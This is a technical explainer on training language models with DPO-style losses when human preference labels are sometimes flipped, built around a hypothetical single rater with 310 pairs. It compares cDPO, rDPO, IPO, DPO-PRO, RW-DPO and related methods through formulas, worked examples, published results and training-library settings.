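The invented rater's flip rate is probably between 0.02 and 0.10. She can ignore it and train with plain DPO, or use a loss that accounts for it. Conservative DPO (cDPO) makes the model less confident in every label, robust DPO (rDPO) makes it more confident, and the flip-aware likelihood discounts labels that look wrong. The right choice depends less on the exact flip rate than on whether the model averages over many related labels or memorises them one by one.

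### Four losses for one label

Let m be the margin on a recorded label, and let L(m) = −log sigma(m) be its plain DPO loss. If the record showed the opposite choice, the loss would be L(−m). Since sigma(m) is exp(m) times sigma(−m), the two losses differ by exactly m:

L(−m) = L(m) + m.

The flip-aware likelihood is the flip model's recorded choice probability with sigma(m) in place of p, so

flip-aware loss = −log(epsilon + (1 − 2 epsilon) sigma(m)).

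cDPO counts each label partly as its opposite. With epsilon at 0.1, a recorded choice counts as nine-tenths of a label for the chosen answer and one-tenth of a label for the rejected one:

cDPO loss = (1 − epsilon) L(m) + epsilon L(−m) = L(m) + epsilon × m.

Chowdhury and colleagues show how these two losses are related. The flip-aware loss is the negative logarithm of a weighted average of two probabilities. The cDPO loss is the weighted average of their negative logarithms, which is never smaller than the flip-aware loss. Chowdhury and colleagues credit cDPO, a form of label smoothing, to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors. Label smoothing is an older remedy for overconfident classifiers.

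rDPO is Chowdhury and colleagues' own proposal. It subtracts the opposite label's loss instead of adding it, then rescales:

rDPO loss = ((1 − epsilon) L(m) − epsilon L(−m)) / (1 − 2 epsilon) = L(m) − epsilon × m / (1 − 2 epsilon).

The subtraction makes the loss unbiased, which means that its average over random flips equals the plain loss on the unflipped label. To see why, let m be the margin on the choice the rater would have made without a slip, and write A for L(m) and B for L(−m). With probability 1 − epsilon, the record is right and the rDPO loss is ((1 − epsilon)A − epsilon B)/(1 − 2 epsilon). With probability epsilon, the record is reversed, so A and B change places. In the average, A is multiplied by

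((1 − epsilon)² − epsilon²) / (1 − 2 epsilon) = 1,

and B by (−epsilon(1 − epsilon) + epsilon(1 − epsilon)) / (1 − 2 epsilon) = 0. Only A remains.

For a margin of 2 and a flip rate of 0.1, the rDPO loss is −0.12 if the label is right and 2.38 if it is flipped. Weighted by their probabilities, 90% and 10%, these values average 0.13, which is the plain DPO loss on the right label. But their standard deviation is 0.75, about six times the loss being estimated.

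### How hard each label pushes

A label's weight in a training step is the rate at which its loss falls as the margin m grows. Plain DPO's weight is sigma(−m). cDPO subtracts epsilon from it, and rDPO adds epsilon/(1 − 2 epsilon), which is 0.125 when epsilon is 0.1.

The flip-aware likelihood multiplies the weight instead. A flip rate of 0.1 is equivalent to tossing a coin on a fifth of the pairs, and the multiplier is the probability that this label did not come from a coin toss:

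(1 − 2 epsilon) sigma(m) / (epsilon + (1 − 2 epsilon) sigma(m)).

The table gives the weights for epsilon = 0.1. A negative margin means that the model currently ranks the answers against the label.

| Margin | Plain DPO | cDPO | Flip-aware | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.11 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
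| 4 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

At the start of training, every margin is zero, so each loss gives all labels the same weight. The first step has the same direction under all four losses and differs only in size. Later, cDPO's weight becomes negative on pairs with large margins, so training reduces those margins.

rDPO pushes harder than plain DPO on every label, including the flipped ones. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that it moves the model more aggressively in the wrong direction when a label is wrong. They argue that it still gains on average, because fewer than half the labels are flipped.

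Only the flip-aware likelihood gives less weight to a label that strongly contradicts the model. This limits the effect of the rater's slips once the model has learned her taste, but before then it can keep her labels from correcting the model's mistakes. For example, if the model learns early in training that she likes short answers on every topic, her correct labels preferring long answers about travel will look like flips and have little effect.

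### Many labels on the same pair

Suppose the rater would pick the first answer with probability 0.9 without a slip, and the flip rate is 0.1. The record shows the first answer as chosen 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 82% of the time. With unlimited judgments and the right epsilon, the four losses settle here:

| Loss | Fitted choice probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| cDPO | 0.756 | 1.13 |
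| Flip-aware | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| rDPO | 0.90 | 2.20 |

Flipping 10% of the choices lowers the recorded share from 0.90 to 0.82, and plain DPO reproduces the 0.82. The flip-aware likelihood and rDPO both recover 0.90, which rDPO calculates as (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8. cDPO moves further from 0.90 because its smoothing lowers the share again, to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.82 = 0.756.

cDPO treats every label as 90% reliable. On this pair, however, a label for the first answer is right 99% of the time (0.81 out of 0.82), and a label for the second is right only half the time (0.09 out of 0.18). Smoothing both equally discards the information in the other labels.

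All four losses still rank the answers in the same order. Each fitted probability rises with p and equals 0.5 when p is 0.5, so correcting for uniform flips never changes which answer ranks first. For close pairs, flips multiply the margin by roughly 1 − 2 epsilon, so lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.08 under plain DPO would have nearly the same effect on the model's output as rDPO's correction.

Flips that are more common in one direction can reverse the learned ranking. Suppose the rater prefers the short answer 60% of the time, but clicks the long one out of habit on 30% of those occasions. If she makes no mistakes the other way, the record shows the short answer as chosen only 42% of the time. All four losses will then rank the long answer first, because a single epsilon for both directions can't turn that 42% into a majority.

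### One label per pair

The invented rater labeled most pairs only once. If the model is flexible enough to fit each pair separately, the losses behave very differently than they do with unlimited data.

cDPO has a natural stopping point. Its weight reaches zero when sigma(−m) equals epsilon, which for epsilon = 0.1 happens at a margin of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. Beyond that, the loss rises. Plain DPO has no such point, though its push fades as the margin grows. The flip-aware loss also keeps falling, but it levels off just above 0.1.

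Under rDPO, the push never falls below 0.125. The loss is −0.12 at a margin of 2, −0.48 at 4 and −1.25 at 10, and it keeps falling unless something else limits the margins. A flipped label therefore pushes its margin in the wrong direction as persistently as a correct label pushes its margin in the right one.

This doesn't contradict the proof that rDPO is unbiased. The proof averages over possible flips while holding the model fixed, but in training the model adapts to the particular labels it receives. When a pair has many labels, a very large margin makes the loss on the opposing labels very large, which keeps the average from falling indefinitely. A pair with only one label has no opposing label to limit the fall. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid the problem in their theory by assuming bounded parameters, and in practice someone has to stop the run early.

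When the model averages over many labels, rDPO gets its preferences right and cDPO shrinks them too far. The ranking reverses when the model memorises single labels, because cDPO then prevents the false certainty that rDPO encourages. Someone tuning a model with billions of parameters on 310 pairs has more reason to worry about memorisation.

### The effect of a wrong epsilon

rDPO is also sensitive to overestimates of the flip rate. Take a rater who never slips and picks the first answer with probability 0.9. Someone who mistakes her close calls for flips might set epsilon to 0.1. rDPO then aims for (0.9 − 0.1)/0.8 = 1, which means certainty and an infinite margin, even with unlimited data. For a pair with p = 0.95, the target would be 1.06. No probability can reach that, so the loss falls forever.

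The invented rater could easily make this mistake. Her retest error rate is 0.10, but her clear pairs point to a flip rate of perhaps 0.02 to 0.04. Suppose the true rate is 0.02. A pair with p = 0.9 then has a recorded probability of 0.884, and with many labels the fits are as follows, with margins in brackets:

| Epsilon in the loss | rDPO | cDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.88 (2.03) | 0.88 (2.03) |
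| 0.02 | 0.90 (2.20) | 0.87 (1.89) |
| 0.04 | 0.92 (2.41) | 0.85 (1.76) |
| 0.10 | 0.98 (3.89) | 0.81 (1.43) |

Ignoring the flips makes the margin 0.17 too small, while setting the flip rate to 0.10 in rDPO makes it 1.69 too large, about ten times the error. The flip-aware likelihood gives the same fits as rDPO here, so it is just as sensitive to an overestimated flip rate. A rater using either method should choose a rate near the low end of her estimates. With cDPO, an overestimate makes the margin too small, which is usually less of a problem.

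### What the rDPO guarantee covers

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that a model trained with rDPO approaches the best possible one as the labels accumulate. Besides the flip model with a known epsilon below one half, they assume that the model's scores depend linearly on d features of an answer, as if training changed only the last layer of the network. Finally, the reference model's answers must vary in every direction those features allow. If the compared answers also differ in all d directions, the reward lost through imperfect training is at most proportional to

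sqrt(d / n) / (1 − 2 epsilon),

where n is the number of labels. The remaining factors depend on beta, on how extreme the margins can get and on how well the reference model covers the features.

Because the error shrinks with the square root of n, noisy labels have to be more numerous than clean ones by a factor of 1/(1 − 2 epsilon)². For the invented rater's 310 pairs, with one label each, this gives:

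| Flip rate | Clean labels that 310 noisy ones are worth | Noisy labels needed to match 310 clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 310 | 310 |
| 0.02 | 286 | 336 |
| 0.04 | 262 | 366 |
| 0.10 | 198 | 484 |
| 0.20 | 112 | 861 |
| 0.40 | 12 | 7,750 |

Flips reduce the statistical information that labels carry about the reward difference, and changing the loss can't restore it. On an evenly balanced pair, a label with a flip rate of 0.1 carries 64% as much information as a clean one. The share is lower on pairs with a clear preference, falling to 39% at p = 0.9.

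The theorem guarantees her almost nothing. Llama models have 4,096 such features (Im and Li, 2025, *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*), and her 310 pairs can differ in at most 310 independent directions. Chowdhury and colleagues have a weaker bound for this situation, with an extra term proportional to (d/n)^(1/4). With d = 4,096 features and n = 310 pairs, that term is about 1.9. Ignoring constants, it would allow her to lose nearly twice the largest possible reward. If training changes the whole network, part of the error bound remains no matter how many labels she collects.

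### The 2024 experiments

rDPO did very well in its first test, which suited it closely. Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2 large, already an old model in 2024, continue film reviews from the IMDb website. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the aim was to write positive reviews. They discarded pairs with nearly equal scores, kept 10,000 for training and reversed each label with probability 0.4. After 1,000 training steps, the average rewards were:

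| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Plain DPO, labels without flips | 0.99 |
| rDPO | 0.99 |
| SLiC | 0.90 |
| Plain DPO | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.83 |
| Identity preference optimization (IPO) | 0.82 |

SLiC is a related method that stops pushing once the margin reaches 1.

These flips were artificial and uniform. A formula had chosen the original labels, and the researchers had removed the close calls, so nearly all the noise in the data was the kind that rDPO corrects. By the formula above, 10,000 labels with 40% flips are worth about 400 clean ones, which seems to be enough to learn that positive reviews are better. Training also lasted only 1.6 passes through the data, too short for much memorisation.

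cDPO's weak result is expected at such a high flip rate. When the right answer is certain, it is recorded as chosen 60% of the time, so plain DPO's target margin is 0.41. Smoothing with epsilon at 0.4 reduces that target to 0.08, which leaves almost no preference. Smoothing did help when the researchers trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning. It raised the average reward from 0.78 to 0.87, though the rDPO correction did better, at 0.94.

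Their other test used Anthropic's HH dataset, with human labels and no added flips. They tried values of epsilon from 0.1 to 0.4 for rDPO, and ranking of test pairs was best at 0.1, the smallest. With Llama-2-7B as the model and GPT-4 as the judge, rDPO improved the win rate against the dataset's chosen answers by 51.2% over the starting model, compared with 45.8% for plain DPO and 39.2% for cDPO.

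The HH comparison is more relevant to a real rater, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers tuned epsilon for rDPO, gave cDPO the same value, and reported no uncertainty for the win rates. HH also pools many people's choices, so an epsilon that works well on it may not suit one person.

### Why short training tolerates flips

Plain DPO may need less correction than the theory suggests, because people seldom train until the loss reaches its minimum. Im and Li analyse the early part of training, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. In their mathematical model, prompts fall into two clusters, and each cluster has its own preferred answer, which is a single token (a word or part of one). They prove that if the clusters are distinct and there are enough labels, the trained model ranks almost all new pairs correctly at any flip rate up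 to a limit below one half.

The reason is easiest to see at the first step, when all labels have the same weight, so the model moves along the average difference between chosen and rejected answers. Random flips shrink that average by a factor of 1 − 2 epsilon but don't change its direction. The result covers DPO, IPO and SLiC. With small adjustments, it also covers labels that are random because the choice was close, so early in training it matters little whether an odd label came from a mistake or a close choice.

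The limit on the flip rate depends on how tight the clusters are and how many labels there are. With n labels and a tightness of c, it is one half minus a term proportional to

((2 + c)/c) × sqrt(log(n) / n).

If the unknown constant in front of this term were 1, 310 labels would be enough for flip rates up to 0.23 when c = 2, but only up to 0.09 when c = 1. Im and Li's experiments with Llama-3.1-8B are broadly consistent with this. Flips reduced accuracy more on some datasets than on others, depending on how well separated the examples were.

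Each of their datasets repeats one distinction, such as whether a statement expresses a particular trait. The invented rater's general preference for short answers is similar, because dozens of her labels concern it. Only a handful may concern how she thinks a mortgage should be explained, so flipping one of those could change the average direction.

### IPO's bounded target and the role of beta

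IPO prevents runaway margins in another way, without using a flip rate. Its loss is the squared distance from a fixed target:

IPO loss = (m − 1/2)².

Under IPO, each label pulls the margin to 0.5 and no further. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a popular training library, DPO uses the log-odds of each preference, which become enormous when a preference is nearly certain and outweigh the penalty for moving away from the reference model. IPO uses the probabilities themselves, which can't exceed 1.

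If a share q of many labels favours the first answer, the best margin under IPO is q − 1/2. With flips, this equals (1 − 2 epsilon)(p − 1/2). Uniform flips therefore shrink every margin by the same factor, just as a larger beta would. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that their correction also applies to IPO. Algebra shows that the corrected loss is IPO with beta multiplied by 1 − 2 epsilon, so someone using IPO can tune beta and leave epsilon out.

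By bounding the margin, cDPO and IPO also restore beta's control over how far the model moves, even when each pair has only one label. The table shows how much training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one if the model fits each label fully.

| Loss | Final margin | Change with beta at 0.1 | Change with beta at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| cDPO, epsilon 0.1 | 2.20 | 22 | 4.4 |
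| cDPO, epsilon 0.04 | 3.18 | 32 | 6.4 |
| Plain DPO or rDPO | No limit | No limit | No limit |

A change of 5 in log-odds multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by about 150, and a change of 22 multiplies them by more than three billion. So cDPO at the usual beta of 0.1 is conservative about choice probabilities but can still change the model a great deal. Raising beta limits the damage from a memorised slip but also weakens the response to correct labels.

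IPO's push grows in proportion to the distance from the target, so a label that contradicts a lead of 4 pushes nine times as hard as one on an undecided pair. With plain DPO, it pushes only twice as hard. This weakness may partly explain why IPO came last on the film reviews.

### DPO-PRO and repeats as soft labels

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) consider a single estimated flip rate for all pairs too strong an assumption. Their *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* proposes DPO-PRO, which accounts for label errors without assuming how they arose. It starts from a soft label q, the estimated probability that the rater prefers the first answer. It allows the true probability to lie anywhere within sqrt(rho × q(1 − q)) of q, where rho sets the degree of caution, and trains on the value in that range that gives the current model the highest loss.

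This sounds like a hard problem, but the worst case is always at one end of the range. Using the identity L(−m) = L(m) + m, the loss becomes ordinary DPO on soft labels plus a penalty:

sqrt(rho × q(1 − q)) × |m|.

For very lopsided labels, the range stops at 0 or 1. When a preference is weak enough, meaning q is close to one half, the penalty makes the best margin exactly zero. With rho at 0.1, this happens for every q between about 0.35 and 0.65.

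For a single label, q is 0 or 1 and the penalty vanishes, so DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO. This applies to 260 of the invented rater's 310 pairs. The other 50 would hardly change either. When her two judgments within a sitting agree, q is again 0 or 1, and when they disagree, q is one half and the target margin is already zero under plain DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing single labels first. With epsilon and rho both at 0.1, the margin then stops growing at 1.42, as it would under cDPO with epsilon at about 0.195.

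Their experiments give limited support for the method. They tuned Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on soft labels from a reward model, with flips mixed in at different rates. The table shows how often the same kind of reward model scored the tuned model's answer above the dataset's chosen one.

| Flips | Plain DPO | DPO-PRO, rho 0.008 | DPO-PRO, rho 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 32.6% | 27.2% |
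| 30% | 28.2% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| 60% | 21.8% | 22.0% | 24.1% |

Kim and colleagues say DPO-PRO leads at every noise level on this measure, but plain DPO scored higher at 30% flips. At 60% flips, the labels contradict the true preference on average, so a method does best by learning nothing from them. All the soft labels then lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and with rho at 0.1 the best margin for every pair is zero. DPO-PRO probably leads at 60% because it stays close to the starting model.

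In the other DPO-PRO experiment, a language model wrote scoring rules for a maternal health programme. DPO-PRO won 35.3% of comparisons when trained without flips and 63.9% with 30% flips. Flips are unlikely to have helped that much, so chance probably had a large effect on these results.

Fisch and colleagues apply a similar worst-case idea to reward models. Since noisy labels leave the right reward model uncertain, they take a family of plausible ones and maximise the worst improvement across the family. This avoids choosing a single flip rate, but a rater would have to train several reward models on her 310 pairs.

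The invented rater's repeats can supply a simpler kind of soft label, even for pairs she judged once. She repeated her choice on 41 of 50 pairs, so 0.82 is a reasonable estimate of the chance that she would pick the same answer again after picking it once. With epsilon set to 0.18, cDPO stops increasing the margin at 1.52, which corresponds to that probability. The 0.18 includes close calls, so it isn't her flip rate. Including them is appropriate if the model memorises each label, because a single label can't show whether the choice was close.

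She could also vary the smoothing with her strength ratings. She repeated her choice on 21 of 22 clear pairs (95%) and 20 of 28 close ones (71%), which would give target margins of about 3.0 and 0.9. The figure for clear pairs is based on only one reversal, so a slightly lower target would be safer. For the pairs she judged more than once, she can keep every label in the training data so that conflicting labels offset each other.

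If the model averages over related labels instead of memorising them, smoothing by 0.18 will make its preferences too weak, but it won't reverse them. rDPO with an inflated epsilon could make a mistaken label look certain. With 310 pairs and a flip rate that might be 0.02, cDPO is the safer choice, and a short run of plain DPO is a reasonable alternative.

### Settings in current training libraries

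cDPO needs some care because the same setting can mean different things in different libraries. In TRL, label_smoothing sets epsilon. In 2024, Hugging Face told users to set it above zero for cDPO, or to combine it with the loss type "robust" for rDPO. Hugging Face's current documentation, *DPO Trainer*, describes label_smoothing only for rDPO and a less common loss called EXO, and doesn't mention cDPO. Someone following an old tutorial may therefore get plain DPO without noticing. The similarly named label_smoothing_factor is a separate setting that isn't specific to DPO.

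Other libraries have kept cDPO. PyTorch's torchtune library computes the cDPO loss whenever label_smoothing is above zero. Baseten's training service also uses the setting for cDPO and accepts values from 0 to 0.5. At 0.5, every label counts equally for both answers, so the model learns no preference between them.

In TRL, the loss type "sigmoid" gives plain DPO and "ipo" gives IPO. Beta defaults to 0.1 for both. The documentation gives 0.1 as a typical epsilon for rDPO, but that value came from pooled labels and would be risky for a single consistent rater. Its recipe for reproducing the rDPO paper also sets the learning rate to 0.001, a thousand times the trainer's default, so copying the recipe for a different model could do more harm than the flipped labels.

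If her library lacks cDPO, she can get the same average loss by editing the data. With epsilon at 0.2, she enters each judgment four times as recorded and once with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. Her 310 pairs, with one judgment each, become 1,550 rows. Each pass through the data is then five times as long, so she needs fewer passes.

The training log shows which loss is running, except at the first step, when plain DPO, cDPO and rDPO all give 0.69. With epsilon at 0.2, the average cDPO loss can't fall below 0.50. If the logged average is lower than that, the smoothing is off, and if it becomes negative, the library is probably running rDPO.

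## Weighting or correcting labels one by one

A single flip rate assumes that the invented rater is equally likely to misread or misclick on every pair. Her retest error rate of 0.02 on clear pairs and 0.17 on close ones suggests that she isn't. Much of that gap probably comes from close calls rather than mistakes, but two similar answers are also easier to mix up. If her flip rate is 0.02 on clear pairs and 0.15 on close ones, and 136 of her 310 pairs are clear, the average is about 0.09, which is too high for the clear pairs and too low for the close ones.

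The error matters most when she strongly prefers an answer that the model ranks far below the other. Under the flip-aware likelihood with the correct rate of 0.02, her label on a clear pair with a margin of −4 keeps 46% of its plain DPO weight. With the average rate of 0.09 it keeps only 14%, although such labels could do the most to correct the model. On close pairs, the average rate gives her labels too much weight. At a margin of −1, a label keeps 71% of its weight instead of the correct 56%.

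Several methods avoid this by weighting each label separately. Most use the model's own margin as evidence that a label is wrong, and one uses features of the pair, such as length.

### How much a surprising label can reveal

Suppose we knew the true reward difference on a pair, and the rater's label favours the worse answer. She may have made a slip, or she may really have preferred that answer on the day. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a slip is

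epsilon × p / (epsilon × p + (1 − epsilon)(1 − p)),

where p is the chance that she would pick the better answer.

| Reward difference | Probability of a slip, flip rate 0.02 | Probability of a slip, flip rate 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

When a person likes two responses almost equally, a surprising label usually reflects a close call. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proves that finding every flipped label, with only one label per pair, requires reward differences that grow with the logarithm of the number of pairs. For 310 pairs that is about 5.7, so the person would have to choose the higher-reward response 99.7% of the time on every pair.

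The same paper points out that a model learns which qualities she likes from clear pairs and how strongly she likes them from close pairs. Flips on close pairs therefore make her preferences look weaker than they are, and no method can correct this from a single label per pair.

### Giving surprising labels less weight

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, proposed Dr. DPO, which replaces the average DPO loss with

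−beta' × log(average of sigma(margin)^(1/beta')).

Beta' is a new setting, separate from beta. In its gradient, this loss multiplies each label's plain DPO weight by sigma(margin)^(1/beta'), divided by the average of that quantity over the batch (the labels in one training step). A label that contradicts the model has a small sigma(margin), so it loses weight. A smaller beta' makes the effect stronger. Among slightly reweighted versions of the data, the formula favours the one that the model already fits best, which is the opposite of the worst case that Wu and colleagues say the method prepares for.

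*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also reduces the weight of labels that contradict the model, though never to zero. It then discards a fixed share of the labels, those with the highest losses, retrains on the rest and repeats. If the invented rater had a flip rate of 0.04 and discarded 20% of her 310 labels, she would lose 62 labels to remove at most 12 flipped ones.

Liang and colleagues also show why the plain DPO loss is unreliable for choosing which labels to discard. In a dataset with 30% flipped labels, for pairs where p is 0.6, a flipped label is certain to have a higher loss than a correct one only if the model's probabilities are within 4 percentage points of their best-fitting values. For pairs where p is 0.95, being within 18 points is enough. Hölder-DPO, the source of one of the error-rate estimates above, likewise ignores labels to which the model assigns very low probability.

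*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) can also reverse labels. It trains on the recorded choices for the first 30% of the run, then mixes in the loss for the opposite choice on the labels with the most negative margins, limiting the total mixing in each batch. It also shrinks the largest losses towards the batch's 70th percentile. When Liu and colleagues tested the two parts separately, shrinking large losses helped more than reversing labels.

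### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or tied

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, treat each label as possibly clean, flipped or tied, where "tied" means that the pair says little about which answer is better. After a short period of plain DPO, each training step works like this:

1. Compute each label's margin, subtract the running average margin and divide by the running standard deviation. Call the result z.
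2. Multiply a starting weight for "clean" by exp(z/0.55), one for "flipped" by exp(−z/0.55) and one for "tied" by exp(−|z|/1.15). Scale the three results so that they add up to 1.
3. Use these weights to average three losses. The clean loss favours the recorded choice, the flipped loss favours the opposite one, and the tied loss pulls the margin towards zero.
4. Blend this average with the plain DPO loss. The more one of the three possibilities dominates, the larger the average's share, up to 85%.

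In a run where margins average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, a label with a margin of −2 has a z of −3. The paper doesn't give the starting weights, so this example assumes 0.8 for clean and 0.1 for each of the others. The weight for "flipped" is then above 0.99. The final loss puts about 85% of its weight on the opposite choice and 15% on the recorded one, and at this margin their gradients nearly cancel.

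Subtracting the average can raise a label's weight for "flipped" even when the model ranks the two answers as she did. For example, a label with a margin of 0.2 agrees slightly with the model, but its margin is below the average of 1, so its z is −0.8 and its weight for "flipped" is 0.64.

### RW-DPO: a reliability weight for each label

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proposes RW-DPO, which gives each label a weight w, the probability that the label reflects the rater's true preference. The probability of the recorded choice is w × p + (1 − w)(1 − p), which is the flip model with a separate flip rate, 1 − w, for every label. A single label isn't enough to estimate its flip rate, so the method adds a penalty that keeps w at 1 unless p is well below 1/2.

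Training starts with plain DPO and with every w at 1. The method then divides each margin by the typical spread of the margins, without subtracting the average, so a negative z always means disagreement. If z is above a cut-off of −c, the weight stays at 1. Otherwise, with a = 2 sigma(z) − 1 and lambda = exp(c) − 1, the first update is

w = lambda × (1 − a) / (2 × |a| × (1 + lambda)).

The model then trains on the weighted labels, and the weights are updated again with a penalty that weakens as w falls.

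The same label has a margin of −2 and a spread of 1. With c set to 0.85, as in the paper's language-model experiments, a is −0.76 and lambda is 1.34, so w falls to 0.66. If the margin doesn't change, w settles at 0.64 after further updates. In a different setting, meant for recovering flipped labels, w would fall to 0 and the model would train on the opposite choice.

The table compares how hard each method pushes the model towards the recorded choice on this label.

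| Method | Push at a margin of −2 |
|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.88 |
| Flip-aware likelihood, epsilon 0.1 | 0.43 |
| Dr. DPO, beta' 1 | 0.15 |
| RW-DPO, reduced weight | 0.07 |
| PLC-DPO | 0.03 |
| RW-DPO, reversed | −0.12 |

### Flip rates from features of the pair

FA-DPO, from *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), uses the flip-aware likelihood but predicts a separate epsilon for each pair with a logistic regression. To learn when mistakes are common, the regression uses the lengths of the two answers, the probabilities the language model assigns them and their implied rewards. Training alternates between the regression and the language model. If the predicted epsilon exceeds 0.5, the label counts as evidence for the opposite choice.

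This worked very well when flips followed such a pattern. With 40% of labels flipped, a small model trained with FA-DPO correctly ranked 70.8% of held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, compared with 51.9% for plain DPO. But Xu and colleagues generated the flips with a logistic model of the same kind, reversing every label whose score passed a threshold. They made the test harder by letting FA-DPO see only the lengths, but the flips were still far more predictable than a person's mistakes.

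With one rater, the regression could treat a taste as an error pattern. If she likes long answers only on travel, where answers run longer anyway, the regression might predict that she makes mistakes on long pairs, and FA-DPO would then train the model to write short travel answers. She could reduce this risk by keeping epsilon below 0.5 and predicting it from things unrelated to taste, such as how far into a sitting she was. But a regression needs examples of mistakes, and at a flip rate of 0.04 she has only about 12. Two fixed rates, one for clear pairs and one for close pairs, would be more realistic.

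### What the comparisons found

Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on about 27,000 judgments of which answer was safer. They reversed up to 30% of the labels at random and had GPT-4.1 mini judge the trained models' answers. The table shows win rates in percent.

| Labels reversed | Plain DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO | CompassDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.2 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 57.4 | 59.9 |
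| 10% | 45.1 | 44.4 | 46.3 | 56.6 | 58.2 |
| 20% | 43.2 | 43.9 | 44.1 | 54.8 | 56.5 |
| 30% | 41.8 | 42.7 | 43.0 | 52.9 | 55.1 |

CompassDPO led at every flip rate, but its lead over plain DPO was largest with no added flips. When added flips rose from 0% to 30%, it lost 4.8 points, twice as many as plain DPO. This may be because the original labels already contained many errors, or because the method helps for reasons unrelated to flips. The share of unsafe answers better supports the claim of robustness. According to one of the two automated safety judges, that share rose 9 points to 22% under CompassDPO and 12 points to 69% under plain DPO.

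The RW-DPO simulations are more informative about flips because the true preferences are known. Each simulated dataset had 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons, and preferences depended on 10 or 50 features. Some flips were random, and others were more common on pairs with a certain irrelevant feature, as if a rater were careless about one kind of answer. The table shows the error in the estimated preferences relative to the size of the true preferences.

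| Flips | Plain DPO | rDPO | Flip-aware, one rate | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10% | 0.364 | 0.219 | 0.212 | 0.222 | 0.227 |
| Random, 30% | 0.728 | 0.436 | 0.404 | 0.424 | 0.398 |
| Feature-dependent, 10% | 0.407 | 0.296 | 0.264 | 0.272 | 0.266 |
| Feature-dependent, 30% | 0.759 | 0.631 | 0.606 | 0.609 | 0.599 |
| Feature-dependent, 40% | 0.897 | 0.841 | 0.848 | 0.861 | 0.852 |

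RW-DPO had the lowest average error for both kinds of flip, but its error was only 0.004 lower than that of the flip-aware likelihood with a single rate. At 10% flips, the highest rate that seems plausible for the invented rater, the single-rate likelihood did slightly better. When feature-dependent flips reached 40%, every method failed. Their estimates of the direction of preference were off by 58 or 59 degrees, compared with 9 degrees for a fit to the correct labels.

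Another simulation flipped labels only on clear pairs, those with reward differences of at least 3.5. RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the correct ones, while PLC-DPO flagged 15% of the correct ones. Simply leaving out the worst-fitting labels did about as well as RW-DPO, removing 94% of the flipped labels and 0.4% of the correct ones.

That precision disappeared when the researchers trained a real language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. With 10% of labels flipped, RW-DPO flagged 31% of the flipped labels and 11% of the correct ones, so about three-quarters of its flags were wrong. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than random corrections would.

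Yet an automated judge preferred both methods' answers to those of plain DPO trained on unflipped labels. With 30% of labels flipped, RW-DPO won 55.1% of these comparisons and PLC-DPO won 54.0%, while plain DPO trained on the flipped labels won 34.5%. PLC-DPO hardly identified the flips, so much of the benefit probably comes from limiting large updates in general.

Win rate may also be the wrong measure for a personal model, because the judge was a reward model that reflects general preferences. A rater who wants a model to learn her own preferences has reason to care more about accuracy on her choices. After training with 30% of the labels flipped, plain DPO was right on 65.3% of held-out pairs with correct labels, compared with 61.2% for RW-DPO and 61.0% for PLC-DPO. cDPO had the best accuracy (66.9%) and the worst win rate (29.9%).

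### When the surprise is her taste

Like the flip-aware likelihood, methods that weight labels one by one can keep the model from learning an exception to the invented rater's usual taste. Suppose 30 labels for long travel answers each have a margin of −2. Their pushes add up to 26 under plain DPO but only 2.2 under RW-DPO.

A careful method might detect a pattern in thirty related labels. But if only three of her pairs concern travel, the data can't show whether she likes long travel answers or misclicked three times. Most of her more specific preferences will appear in too few pairs to distinguish them from mistakes.

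Early mistakes can also reinforce themselves, because the model trains on its own estimates of which labels are reliable. Cho and colleagues call this self-confirmation. When they flipped 20% of the labels, a flipped label received a higher "flipped" weight than an unflipped one 73% of the time, and a longer period of plain DPO hardly changed this. When they flipped only 5%, choosing hard pairs, the figure fell to 29%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The second test is closer to the case of a fairly careful person who mostly makes mistakes on close calls.

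Cho and colleagues expect PLC-DPO to fall back to plain DPO on very small datasets, because none of its three possibilities would stand out. This may not happen, because PLC-DPO divides the margins by their standard deviation, which gives them the same spread however little the model has learned, unless the standard deviation is below a fixed minimum. The default settings also use plain DPO for only 7% of training, which is less than one training step with 310 pairs, batches of 64 and two passes through the data.

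### Asking again about flagged pairs

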